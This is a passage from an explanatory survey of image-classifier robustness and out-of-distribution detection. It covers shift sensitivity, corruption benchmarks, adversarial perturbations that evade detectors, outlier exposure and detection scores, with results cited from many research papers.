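Moving every value in the opposite direction lowers the score by the same amount. The table shows how shifts of up to this size can cause all three errors in a system that rejects inputs classified with less than 80% confidence.

| Picture | Gap before | Shift | Gap after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 (95% dog) | −5.9 | −2.9 (95% cat) | Accepted as a cat |
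| Dog | 3 (95% dog) | −2.9 | 0.1 (52% dog) | Rejected |
| Aeroplane | 0 (50% dog) | +5.9 | 5.9 (99.7% dog) | Accepted as a dog |

The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If each value moves up or down by one step at random, most of the effects cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015, almost 400 times smaller than the worst case. Faint random noise can therefore be harmless to a network that an equally faint deliberate change would mislead.

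A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the same arithmetic applies to any change small enough to stay within one linear region. It also applies to detection scores that depend on the logits, so adding such a detector doesn't remove the problem.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) cites a related theoretical result by Gilmer and colleagues. On some simple datasets, any classifier that makes any errors can also be misled by changes whose size is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, so smaller changes are enough when the input has more values.

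### Why the exact position of an object matters

Accidental changes are rarely the worst possible ones, so the errors they cause need a further explanation. One is how convolutional networks process position. Such a network applies the same pattern detector, say for a dog's ear, at every position in the image. If the dog moves one pixel to the right, the map of responses should do the same, and their sum should not change.

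*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) explains that this reasoning ignores downsampling. To save computation, most networks have several layers that keep the responses at only some positions, such as every second one. If a feature responds only when an ear is exactly centred, and the network keeps only the even positions, moving the ear from position 10 to position 11 removes the response.

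Downsampling accumulates over the layers. In InceptionResNetV2, a widely used network, the combined factor is 60 in each direction, so the architecture guarantees an identical output for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

In a linear system, blurring the responses before discarding some of them solves the problem, because each response spreads to positions that remain. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why this isn't enough in a neural network. In a simplified version of their example, a single response of 4 and a copy shifted by one position go through the same steps. The blur moves a quarter of the response to each of the two neighbouring positions.

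| Step | Original | Shifted copy | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Blur | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Keep only values above 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0 and 2 |

Blurring keeps the two sums equal until the last step, which acts like a ReLU with a threshold. After that step, the sums differ completely. In one test, networks retrained with blurring before downsampling still changed their label after a one-pixel shift in about 15% of cases.

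Azulay and Weiss also trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with downsampling and one without. Both reached an accuracy of about 80%, but only the one without downsampling gave the same output after every shift. This is strong evidence that downsampling makes a network's output change when the image shifts. However, a network without downsampling would need too much computation for large images.

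### Why training doesn't remove the sensitivity

Image classifiers usually train on randomly placed crops of each picture, so they could learn to ignore position even if their architecture doesn't ensure it. Azulay and Weiss found that classifiers learn this mainly for pictures that resemble the training examples. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Almost all of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can classify all of these correctly without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

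One test of this explanation measured how closely the features of a picture matched those of its ten most similar training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label of the most typical pictures, those with the closest matches, but it changed the label of the least typical ones almost 30% of the time. Three networks with different architectures showed much the same pattern, which suggests that their shared training data was an important cause.

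This probably matters for unknown inputs, which will often be atypical because the training set contains no examples of their class. Their labels and scores are therefore likely to be less stable than those of known inputs. The experiment included only known classes, so it doesn't test this directly.

### How often does a one-pixel shift change the answer?

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When they cut a random square from each picture and moved the square by one pixel, 5% to 14% of the labels changed, and the probability of the original class changed by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. When they instead shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, 11% to 29% of the labels changed.

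The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from the higher range, which was measured on pictures unlike those in training. The range for ordinary crops is a better estimate for normal use. Both ranges are notable because the researchers applied the same kind of shift to every picture and didn't search for shifts that would cause errors.

Newer networks are more stable but not fully reliable. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera, in which the picture loses a column of pixels on one side and gains a new one on the other. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stayed fully visible. The table shows how often a one-pixel shift changed the label, and how often it changed which other picture of the same class had the most similar features. "Worst" means that at least one of the one-pixel shifts caused a change.

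| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar picture, random shift | Most similar picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24% | 54% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15% | 38% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4% | 10% |

AFC was the most stable network in the table, although it had much less training data than OpenCLIP, which trained on two billion image-text pairs, or DINOv2, which trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images. AFC is a convolutional network designed to give the same output when an image shifts circularly, meaning that pixels leaving one side reappear on the other. This guarantee doesn't cover realistic shifts, which bring new pixels into the picture.

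Shifman and Weiss emphasise that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the features of about 40% of images. They count an image if the worst shift changes which picture is most similar to it. The search covered 1,300 pictures of the same class, many of which may be almost equally similar, so a tiny movement in feature space could change the result. The figure therefore doesn't show that a detector's score would change much. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example, for instance, could give almost the same score even if the nearest example changes.

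Larger shifts had a larger effect. When the crop could move by up to nine pixels, at least one shift changed DINOv2's label for 16% of the pictures.

Shifman and Weiss propose a simple way to reduce these errors without retraining. A fixed formula scores every smaller crop of the image, and only the crop with the highest score goes to the network. If the image shifts by one pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. With DINOv2, the method reduced label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The method helps only if the shift is small compared with the range of possible crops.

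### Do vision-language models have the same problem?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also change their answers after small shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images left or right by 4 to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels pushed off one edge around to the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers, and for 19% of the images, at least one shift changed its answer. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%.

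The question stayed the same and the image looked almost identical, so nearly all of these changes were unjustified. But the questions came from a collection designed to be difficult for such models, so the rates may be lower on ordinary questions. The models are also no longer current.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates in a newer but small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifts changed 6% of its answers, and at least one shift changed the answer for 17% of the images. Larger models were more accurate but weren't more stable.

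The small model's accuracy hardly reflected this instability. Shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of only 76. Comparing only average accuracy before and after a shift would therefore miss most of the changes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers were much more likely to be correct if they stayed the same under small changes to the input, so instability can serve as a warning sign. But they tested this on questions that had an answer, and an unknown input could still receive the same wrong label after every change.

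### What happens when image quality falls?

Noise, blur and bad weather are usually easier to see than a one-pixel shift, but people can often still recognise the object. To measure their effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, motion blur, fog and image compression. Each type has five levels of severity, from barely visible to very damaging.

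Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of the older AlexNet. If E_s,c is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the score for that corruption is

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c(network) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet).

The average over the 15 types is 100% for AlexNet and 76.7% for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 made about a quarter fewer errors on corrupted images. But its error rate on clean images was also lower, at 24% compared with AlexNet's 44%.

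A second version of the score subtracts the error rate on clean images before dividing, so it measures how much each network's error rate rises when the images are corrupted. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Networks had become more accurate overall over several years, but corruption raised their error rates no less than before.

Larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101, for example, scored 62.2 on the main measure and 80.1 on the second. All these networks date from 2018 or earlier and were trained only on clean ImageNet images, so later networks with more parameters and more varied training data may be considerably more robust.

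Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences that change gradually. In one kind, the picture's size changes slightly from frame to frame. A smaller network, ResNet-18, gave neighbouring frames different labels 15.6% of the time.

Reliance on texture probably explains part of the damage, because noise and blur affect fine detail more than overall shape. When ResNet-50 was also trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures, its main score, where lower is better, improved from 76.7 to 69.3.

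### New photographs of the same classes

Accuracy can fall even when nobody has altered the pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the procedure that produced the original. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired workers through the same online service and gave them the same instructions. The new set had 10,000 pictures from the same 1,000 classes.

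Every network tested did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 pictures, chance explains a difference of only about one point.

One possible reason is that researchers had spent years choosing networks that did well on the original test pictures. In that case, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most rounds of selection. In fact they lost slightly less, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. New accuracy followed the original closely:

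new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder to classify. When they used only the easiest candidates from the same pool, accuracy returned almost to its original level. Small differences in how people select pictures can therefore change accuracy as much as years of progress in network design. A newer network with an original accuracy of 90% would score about 80% on the new set if the same line held.

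The drop shows how easily accuracy can fall without any obvious change in the data. It doesn't measure failure on unknown inputs, because every new picture belonged to a class these networks had available to choose.

### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

A drop in accuracy is less dangerous if confidence falls with it. Suppose a network is calibrated on clean images and classifies 76% of them correctly, but only 54% of corrupted ones. To stay calibrated, its average confidence must also fall by 22 points. If it falls by only 10, the network is 12 points overconfident on corrupted images.

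Temperature scaling doesn't ensure that confidence falls by the right amount, because a constant that suits clean images may be wrong for corrupted ones. The error can grow as the corruption becomes more severe.

Minderer and colleagues tested networks on blurred pictures and drawings and found that newer image classifiers are better calibrated. But good average calibration doesn't make individual confidence scores stable. In an example from Shifman and Weiss, DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" rose and fell sharply as the crop moved a few pixels across the same photograph. A system with a fixed confidence threshold could accept the golf ball at one position and reject it at the next.

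### Do detectors reject known objects that look different?

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 21 detectors using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured how well each detector separated altered pictures of known classes from the originals, and also tested the detectors on unknown classes. The table shows the AUROC for six of the detectors.

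| Detection score | New photographs (known) | Corrupted images (known) | Other styles (known) | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| OpenMax | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mondal and colleagues' own score | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

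The new photographs come from Recht and colleagues' test set, and the corrupted images come from ImageNet-C. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's features to those of similar training images. Mondal and colleagues calculate their own score by reshaping the features and then computing the energy score.

For 19 of the 21 detectors, the AUROC was higher for corrupted images of known classes than for near unknowns. These detectors therefore tended to score a blurred or noisy photo of a dog as less familiar than a clear photo of a new but similar animal. A threshold strict enough to reject most near unknowns is likely to reject many corrupted images of known classes too. OpenMax was one of the two exceptions, but it was only average on near unknowns.

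This helps explain why most detectors did worse in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark once the known inputs included changed images.

Mondal and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. Like Anthony and colleagues, they want a detector to flag changed images, so they count a high AUROC on corrupted images as a success. This is reasonable for a system that should warn its users whenever an answer might be wrong, but it is a poor measure if the system should recognise a dog in fog and reject only new kinds of animal.

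No detector had an AUROC above 0.59 on the new photographs, even though networks like this one lose about 11 points of accuracy on them. The detectors gave almost no sign that the network had become less reliable, which is a poor result for a system that should give such warnings. For a system meant to reject only new classes, however, an AUROC near 0.5 is ideal here, because every photograph shows a known class.

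The detectors made a different error on artificial images of the known classes, produced by a generative network called BigGAN. Of the 21 detectors, 15 tended to rate these images as more familiar than real photographs (AUROC below 0.5). The images may have had unusually clear versions of the features the classifier uses.

The comparison also included two sets of known images with small deliberate changes designed to mislead the classifier. Sixteen detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.80 on one set, but none exceeded 0.66 on the other. A detector that catches one kind of deliberate change can therefore miss another, even when neither change targets the detector.

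### Can small changes make an unknown input look known?

In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) deliberately changed unknown images to mislead both the classifier and the detector. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of known images. Each change had to produce a particular wrong label and get the image past the detector, without altering any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

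The table shows the share of unknown ImageNet pictures that each system accepted. The last two columns are for a classifier trained to resist deliberate changes ("robust training").

| Detector | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, altered | Robust training, unaltered | Robust training, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 25% | 100% | 73% | 49% |
| Entropic loss | 22% | 97% | 59% | 57% |
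| Mahalanobis | 7% | 89% | 46% | 48% |
| Outlier exposure | 31% | 100% | 69% | 66% |
| Autoencoder | 54% | 83% | 54% | 54% |
| Deep-SVDD | 59% | 100% | 59% | 97% |

ODIN is a refined version of MSP. Outlier exposure, like the entropic loss, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on examples outside the known classes. The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD use a separate model instead of the classifier, so robust training of the classifier can't change their results on unaltered images.

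With ordinary training, every detector accepted most of the altered pictures. The Mahalanobis score was by far the best on unaltered pictures but still accepted 89% of the altered ones. Low error on ordinary unknown images is therefore weak evidence of resistance to deliberate changes. The attacker had full information about the system, so this test measures the worst case, not how often such pictures would appear by accident.

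Some unknown images were too different for changes of this size to succeed. The Mahalanobis score still rejected all of the altered random noise. The autoencoder rejected all of the altered handwritten digits, but most other detectors accepted nearly all of them.

### Why robust training can make ordinary detection worse

Robust training made the classifier much harder to control. For example, 20% of altered pictures got past the ODIN detector with the intended wrong label, down from 100%. But the four detectors that depend on the classifier accepted 46% to 73% of unaltered unknown pictures, up from 7% to 31%.

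Altered pictures passed ODIN less often than unaltered ones, at 49% compared with 73%. This doesn't mean the changes usefully improved detection, because they had to produce both a chosen wrong label and a high detection score, and the two aims may have conflicted. The 73% matters more in practice because those pictures passed without any changes.

Song and colleagues suggest that robust training makes the features less useful for separating known images from unknown ones. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, the known images formed a clearly separate group in the ordinary network but overlapped with unknown images in the robust one. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, so the plot is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the detection results.

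A likely reason is that robust training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, since small changes can exploit them. Some of those patterns may also distinguish unfamiliar objects from known ones. Robust networks may also be less confident about known images. The threshold would then have to be lower to accept 95% of known images, and more unknown images would pass.

### Can ordinary corruption also hide an unknown input?

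Song and colleagues tested 22 kinds of corruption on two detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, and found that corrupting an unknown image could make it easier or harder to detect, even though training images rarely contain blur or noise. The Mahalanobis score originally accepted 7% and 11% of the unknown pictures from two collections of photographs, and about five times as many after blurring and geometric changes. The same changes slightly reduced the share accepted from handwritten digits and a third collection of photographs.

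One possible explanation is that blurring a sharp photograph removes some of the detail that made it look unfamiliar, since the known images in CIFAR-10 are only 32 by 32 pixels and contain little fine detail. Similarly, lowering an image's contrast led density models to assign it a higher probability.

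## How do the four failures interact?

Li and colleagues trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network correctly labelled 95% of the test images from the three classes it knew, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score, which relies on these features, reached an AUROC of only 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

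The failures start with the features the network learns. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur, ears and eyes, which dogs also have. Its training does not reward it for learning how a cat differs from a dog.

Training can even remove such differences. The averages of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions, so those of three classes differ along at most two. As training pulls the examples of each class together, almost all the variation in the features can end up in those few directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on eight specialised image collections, such as satellite photographs and tissue slides. In six of them, the features varied along about as many directions as there were classes, although the network computed 2,048 features. In the extreme case, a network with three classes places every input on a flat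 plane, including an unknown one such as a dog.

Softmax then computes the network's confidence using only the information in the features. Suppose the dog gets a logit of 3 for "cat" and 0 for the other two classes. The network assigns a 91% probability to "cat", as it would for a real cat with the same features. Li and colleagues observed this effect in a smaller network trained on cars and trucks, whose confidence was almost exactly the same for dogs as for trucks.

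The network has no output for "other", so the system can only reject inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it accepts the dog. Raising the threshold to 92% makes it reject the dog, along with every cat that has the same logits.

Finally, the dog's score is so close to the threshold that a tiny change can decide the outcome. If the camera moves slightly and the logit for "cat" falls from 3 to 2.8, the confidence drops to 89% and the system rejects the dog.

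### Does a detection score measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues use examples like this to argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong thing. The user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A distance score measures how unusual the input's features are, and a confidence score measures how unsure the network is about which known label fits. These three properties often occur together, but nothing in the training ensures that they do.

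The first experiment tested how far the features limit detection. A linear classifier was trained on the features of both ImageNet images and unknown images, though a real detector would have no unknown images to train on. It was then tested on new images of both kinds. The experiment covered four networks and three collections of unknown images. On the harder collections, even this "oracle" could not fully separate the unknown images from the ImageNet ones.

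Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one. They also tested only the features from the last layer before the logits.

Even when the features contain a useful difference, a detector has to find it among many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, using the unknown images to choose the best number. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unknowns made detection worse on others, so choosing them would have required knowing which unknowns to expect.

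Confidence scores also fail to separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is known. A photograph of a desk might show both a keyboard and a computer mouse. Giving each label a probability of 50% is reasonable, but the photograph is still a known input. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several valid labels. Confidence scores distinguished these images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

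The opposite error also occurs. The networks assigned as much confidence to pictures of striped textures as to known objects, so all the confidence scores tested were about as bad as guessing at telling the two apart.

Both errors contribute to high error rates. Across 14 networks and three collections of unknown images, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three related scores also averaged above 60%. A standard ResNet-50 with MSP accepted 77% of images from new ImageNet classes, 70% of wildlife photographs and 66% of textures.

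Li and colleagues found even higher acceptance rates for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs from one unfamiliar collection and 83% to 88% from another. But the first collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and accepting those pairs may be right.

Better estimates of uncertainty don't necessarily help detect unknown inputs. Some methods measure uncertainty about a network's parameters, for example by comparing several networks trained separately. That uncertainty shrinks as the number of known examples grows and would disappear with unlimited known examples, but unknown inputs would still exist. In a small test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that a detector of this kind got worse as they added training data.

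### Do detectors respond to new classes or to new styles?

To answer this, researchers need unknown images that differ from the known ones in class but not in style. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) provides 31,807 such images from 637 classes. They come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the usual 1,000 classes also come from, so both sets were gathered in the same way.

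Most of the work was removing doubtful classes. The researchers dropped the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also dropped all living things, because ImageNet's category tree is missing some links between them. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't connect the two. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye, which ruled out pairs such as violin and viola, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

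They also excluded classes that a network could reasonably treat as part of a known one. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles, for example, may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is an animal. By this rule, the dog in the opening example is a doubtful case too, because the network's training data would have been the same whether its users meant "cat" or "animal". The label "cat" is still wrong for a dog, but the error is partly due to unclear instructions.

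Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and the table shows results for six of the detectors. The first column gives the AUROC for separating new classes from ordinary photographs of known classes. The second gives the AUROC for separating new classes from pictures of known classes in other styles, such as paintings and toys. The last three columns show how many correctly labelled images each detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of the new-class images. ViM is a score that combines features and logits.

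| Detection score | AUROC, ordinary photographs | AUROC, other styles | Ordinary photographs rejected | Corrupted images rejected | Other styles rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.480 | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 18% | 66% | 59% |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.378 | 59% | 92% | 80% |
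| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.369 | 58% | 92% | 83% |

None of the newer detectors beat MSP's AUROC by as much as 0.01 on ordinary photographs. All six had an AUROC below 0.5 when the known images were in other styles, so they tended to rate a photograph of a new object as more familiar than a painting of a known one. MSP was the least affected by the change in style.

On an older set of unknowns from a different source, ViM had beaten MSP by 0.043. Its advantage there probably came largely from detecting the change of source. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) supports this explanation by showing that, on a classic benchmark based on handwritten digits, a score designed to detect only covariate shift performed almost perfectly and beat all the earlier detectors.

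Three newer detectors responded more strongly to a change of style than to a new class, even when the images were equally far from the training images. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured the distance from each image to the most similar ImageNet image using a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. The result depends on how well that network measures similarity, but a simpler test supports it. After zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident in the correct label, but the photograph's ViM score fell from higher than 99% of the new-class images' scores to higher than only 62% of them.

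Detectors were also tested on networks with random parameters, which had not been trained on any images. Such a network provides no basis for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC should be 0.5. It was about 0.5 for new classes, but the detectors consistently scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Part of a detector's response to image quality therefore does not depend on what the network has learned.

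The largest logit's small lead over MSP is of little use to a system that should prevent wrong labels, because the lead comes from accepting more of the network's mistakes. The largest logit was better than MSP only at separating new classes from known images that the network labelled wrongly (0.618 against 0.547), because it gave these known images higher scores. It was slightly worse when the network had labelled the known images correctly (0.863 against 0.869).

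Removing all living things also removed some of the hardest unknowns, such as unfamiliar species that resemble known ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) include these in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's own test images for pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and found 655. One was labeled "electric ray" but showed a Denison barb, a different fish. The best detector for EVA02-L, a large recent network, accepted 65% of these images, compared with 19% of those in ImageNet-OOD.

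The gap between those two figures is partly misleading. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so it had probably seen many of the supposedly new classes. The 655 images had already misled human labellers, so they are harder than a random sample of unknowns.

### Can a network detect new classes and still tolerate other changes?

A system can't both label an image and reject it, so its designers have to decide which changes it should tolerate. Yang and colleagues allow for this decision in their survey by suggesting that a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Anthony and colleagues point out that some covariate shifts belong in this group, because they can leave the task without a sensible answer even though the classes are the same. For example, a mark might hide most of a skin lesion.

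Rejecting foxes while recognising dogs in fog involves no such contradiction, but outlier exposure makes it difficult. This method trains the network to give low-confidence predictions for examples from outside the known classes. If a fox and a dog in fog produce similar features, lowering the network's confidence on the fox also lowers it on the dog.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, express this as a lower limit on the loss for known inputs that have changed in appearance:

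loss on changed known inputs ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2d.

Here K is the number of known classes, and L measures how unevenly the network spreads its probability on unknown inputs. Its minimum, log K, occurs when the spread is exactly even. C is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network, and d measures how differently networks of that type can behave on the two groups of inputs. With ten classes, log K is about 2.3, so reducing L from 2.8 to its minimum improves detection but raises the lower limit by 1.

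If d is large, the limit is too low to matter, and a network can do well at both tasks. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that d is usually limited because some unknown inputs closely resemble known ones. The limit applies to the cross-entropy loss, not to the share of wrong labels. A network that assigns a probability of 40% to the correct class and about 7% to each of nine others has a fairly high loss, but its label is still correct. The theorem therefore implies lower confidence, and only experiments can show whether accuracy falls too.

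In experiments on CIFAR-10, training on outliers reduced FPR@95 from 42% to 7% but also lowered accuracy on noisy known images from 87% to 73%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so a test on clean images alone would have missed the drop. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on changed images fell by more than 10 points after outlier exposure.

The effects of this training depend on how heavily it weights the outlier examples. In another set of runs, the smallest weight cut FPR@95 from 35% to 8% and added 4 points to the error rate on noisy images. A weight 1,000 times larger cut FPR@95 only to 6% and added another 5 points to the error rate. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the same kind of training barely reduced accuracy on noisy images, but it also improved FPR@95 by only about 5 points.

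Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by separating the detection score from the class probabilities. Their network produces an amount of evidence for each class. Evidence of 80, 10 and 10 gives the same probabilities as evidence of 8, 1 and 1 (80%, 10% and 10%), but the total is ten times larger. Training on outliers makes the network more uncertain by lowering the total evidence, while leaving the probabilities almost unchanged. A detector can then use the total, the kind of information that softmax discards, to reject an input that has too little evidence, even if one class is much more probable than the others.

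On CIFAR-10, this method had an FPR@95 of 6%. Its accuracy on noisy images was 88%, slightly above the original network's, so the conflict isn't inevitable, at least for noise. But the method needs outliers for training, and its FPR@95 on the 200 ImageNet classes was 49%.

Another approach is to make the network more tolerant. Zhang and colleagues found in their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark that training on altered copies of the known images improved detection, especially when combined with a good detection score. It helped whether the known test images were ordinary photographs or included corrupted images and other styles.

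### Are the four failures really one?

The four failures are distinct, since repairing one doesn't repair the rest. Li and colleagues' argument still suggests that they share a single cause, which is that an ordinary classifier learns only to separate the known classes. This explains why its features can leave out what makes a dog different from a cat, why its confidence is little help in detecting unknown inputs, and why it has no output for them.

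Better calibration would lower the network's confidence about the dog in the opening example, but would lower its confidence about cats with the same features by the same amount. An extra output for "other" couldn't reject the dog without also rejecting those cats. A perfectly stable network would still be wrong, because it would label the dog "cat" from every camera position.

A model can also have good enough features but lack a reject option. Rozumnyi and colleagues showed this with eight vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names. When the models had only the 1,000 known names, the best scores accepted an average of 78% of the 655 unknown images. Adding the correct names of the unknown classes, such as "Denison barb", reduced the average to 14%. The image features were the same in both tests, so most of these unknowns were recognisable, but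 the first test gave the models no suitable name to match them with.

A real system wouldn't have those names in advance. When a language model instead listed things similar to each known class, the average was 59%. Adding alternatives therefore still helps when the unknowns aren't named in advance, but much less.

Yang, Kar and colleagues improved a classifier's features but still required it to choose a known label for every image. They trained it to imitate aspects of DINOv2's features that have little to do with the known classes. When distance scores were then used to detect unknown inputs, the share of images from unrelated collections wrongly accepted as known fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, with no loss of classification accuracy.

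Their results also show that features can work well for detecting one kind of unknown and poorly for another. With DINOv2's own features, a detector accepted as known only 1% of images from unrelated collections, but 81% of images from new classes within the same collection. It could reliably tell a satellite photograph from a tissue slide, but it usually failed to recognize that a slide showed an unfamiliar type of tissue.

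Sensitivity to small changes has some causes that the other failures don't share, including downsampling and the way tiny changes to many pixels add up. These causes would remain even if a network had trained on every kind of unknown. Reducing this sensitivity can also make ordinary detection worse, as Song and colleagues found when they trained classifiers to resist deliberate changes.

The four failures are distinct, but they depend on each other unequally. Features that don't separate known from unknown inputs limit every score and every extra output computed from them. Detection needs both good features and a score or an output that uses the right part of them.

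### Is detection from a classifier still workable?

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a score can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what the user wants. MSP's AUROC of 0.80 on ImageNet-OOD is far from perfect but well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it rises to 0.87 if only the known images that the network labels correctly are counted. The network mislabels many of the known images with low scores, and rejecting those does no harm. Confusing the two kinds of doubt therefore matters less for avoiding wrong labels than for finding new classes, where each ambiguous known image is a false alarm.

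The limits that Li and colleagues measured also apply only to the last layer's features, and earlier layers can contain information that the last one has lost. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that known and unknown images overlapped more at the end of a network than in earlier layers. It then scored images by how their features changed from layer to layer. Adding this information to a variant of the Mahalanobis score lowered FPR@95 in 150 of 160 comparisons. This is good evidence that a classifier contains useful information beyond its last layer's features, although the count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

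Li and colleagues accept that training on a broad range of data reduces the problem, especially if the data include examples similar to the unknown inputs.

Some reported failures may also come from mistakes in the tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unknown, but the network had been trained on them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

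The corrected tests still support part of Li and colleagues' argument. Like them, Balachandran compared detectors with a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unknown class. The classifier scored 0.985 on the memos, so the detectors had missed little there. On messages from a discussion group about Macintosh hardware, it scored 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The network had computed a difference between these messages and the known ones, but the detectors, which had no labelled examples of the unknown class, could not find it.

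## Which remedies address which failure?

Some remedies compute a better detection score from a trained network's logits or features, without changing the network. Others change the training. A new score takes little compute and works on a network already in use, but it can't recover information that the network has discarded. Changing the training can improve the features themselves, though it takes more compute and sometimes makes the network worse at its main task.

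### Scores computed from the logits

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence. With T = 10, the logits 10, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 54% instead of 99.95%. But the logits 2, −6 and −7 also give 54%, because the differences between the logits are the same in both sets.

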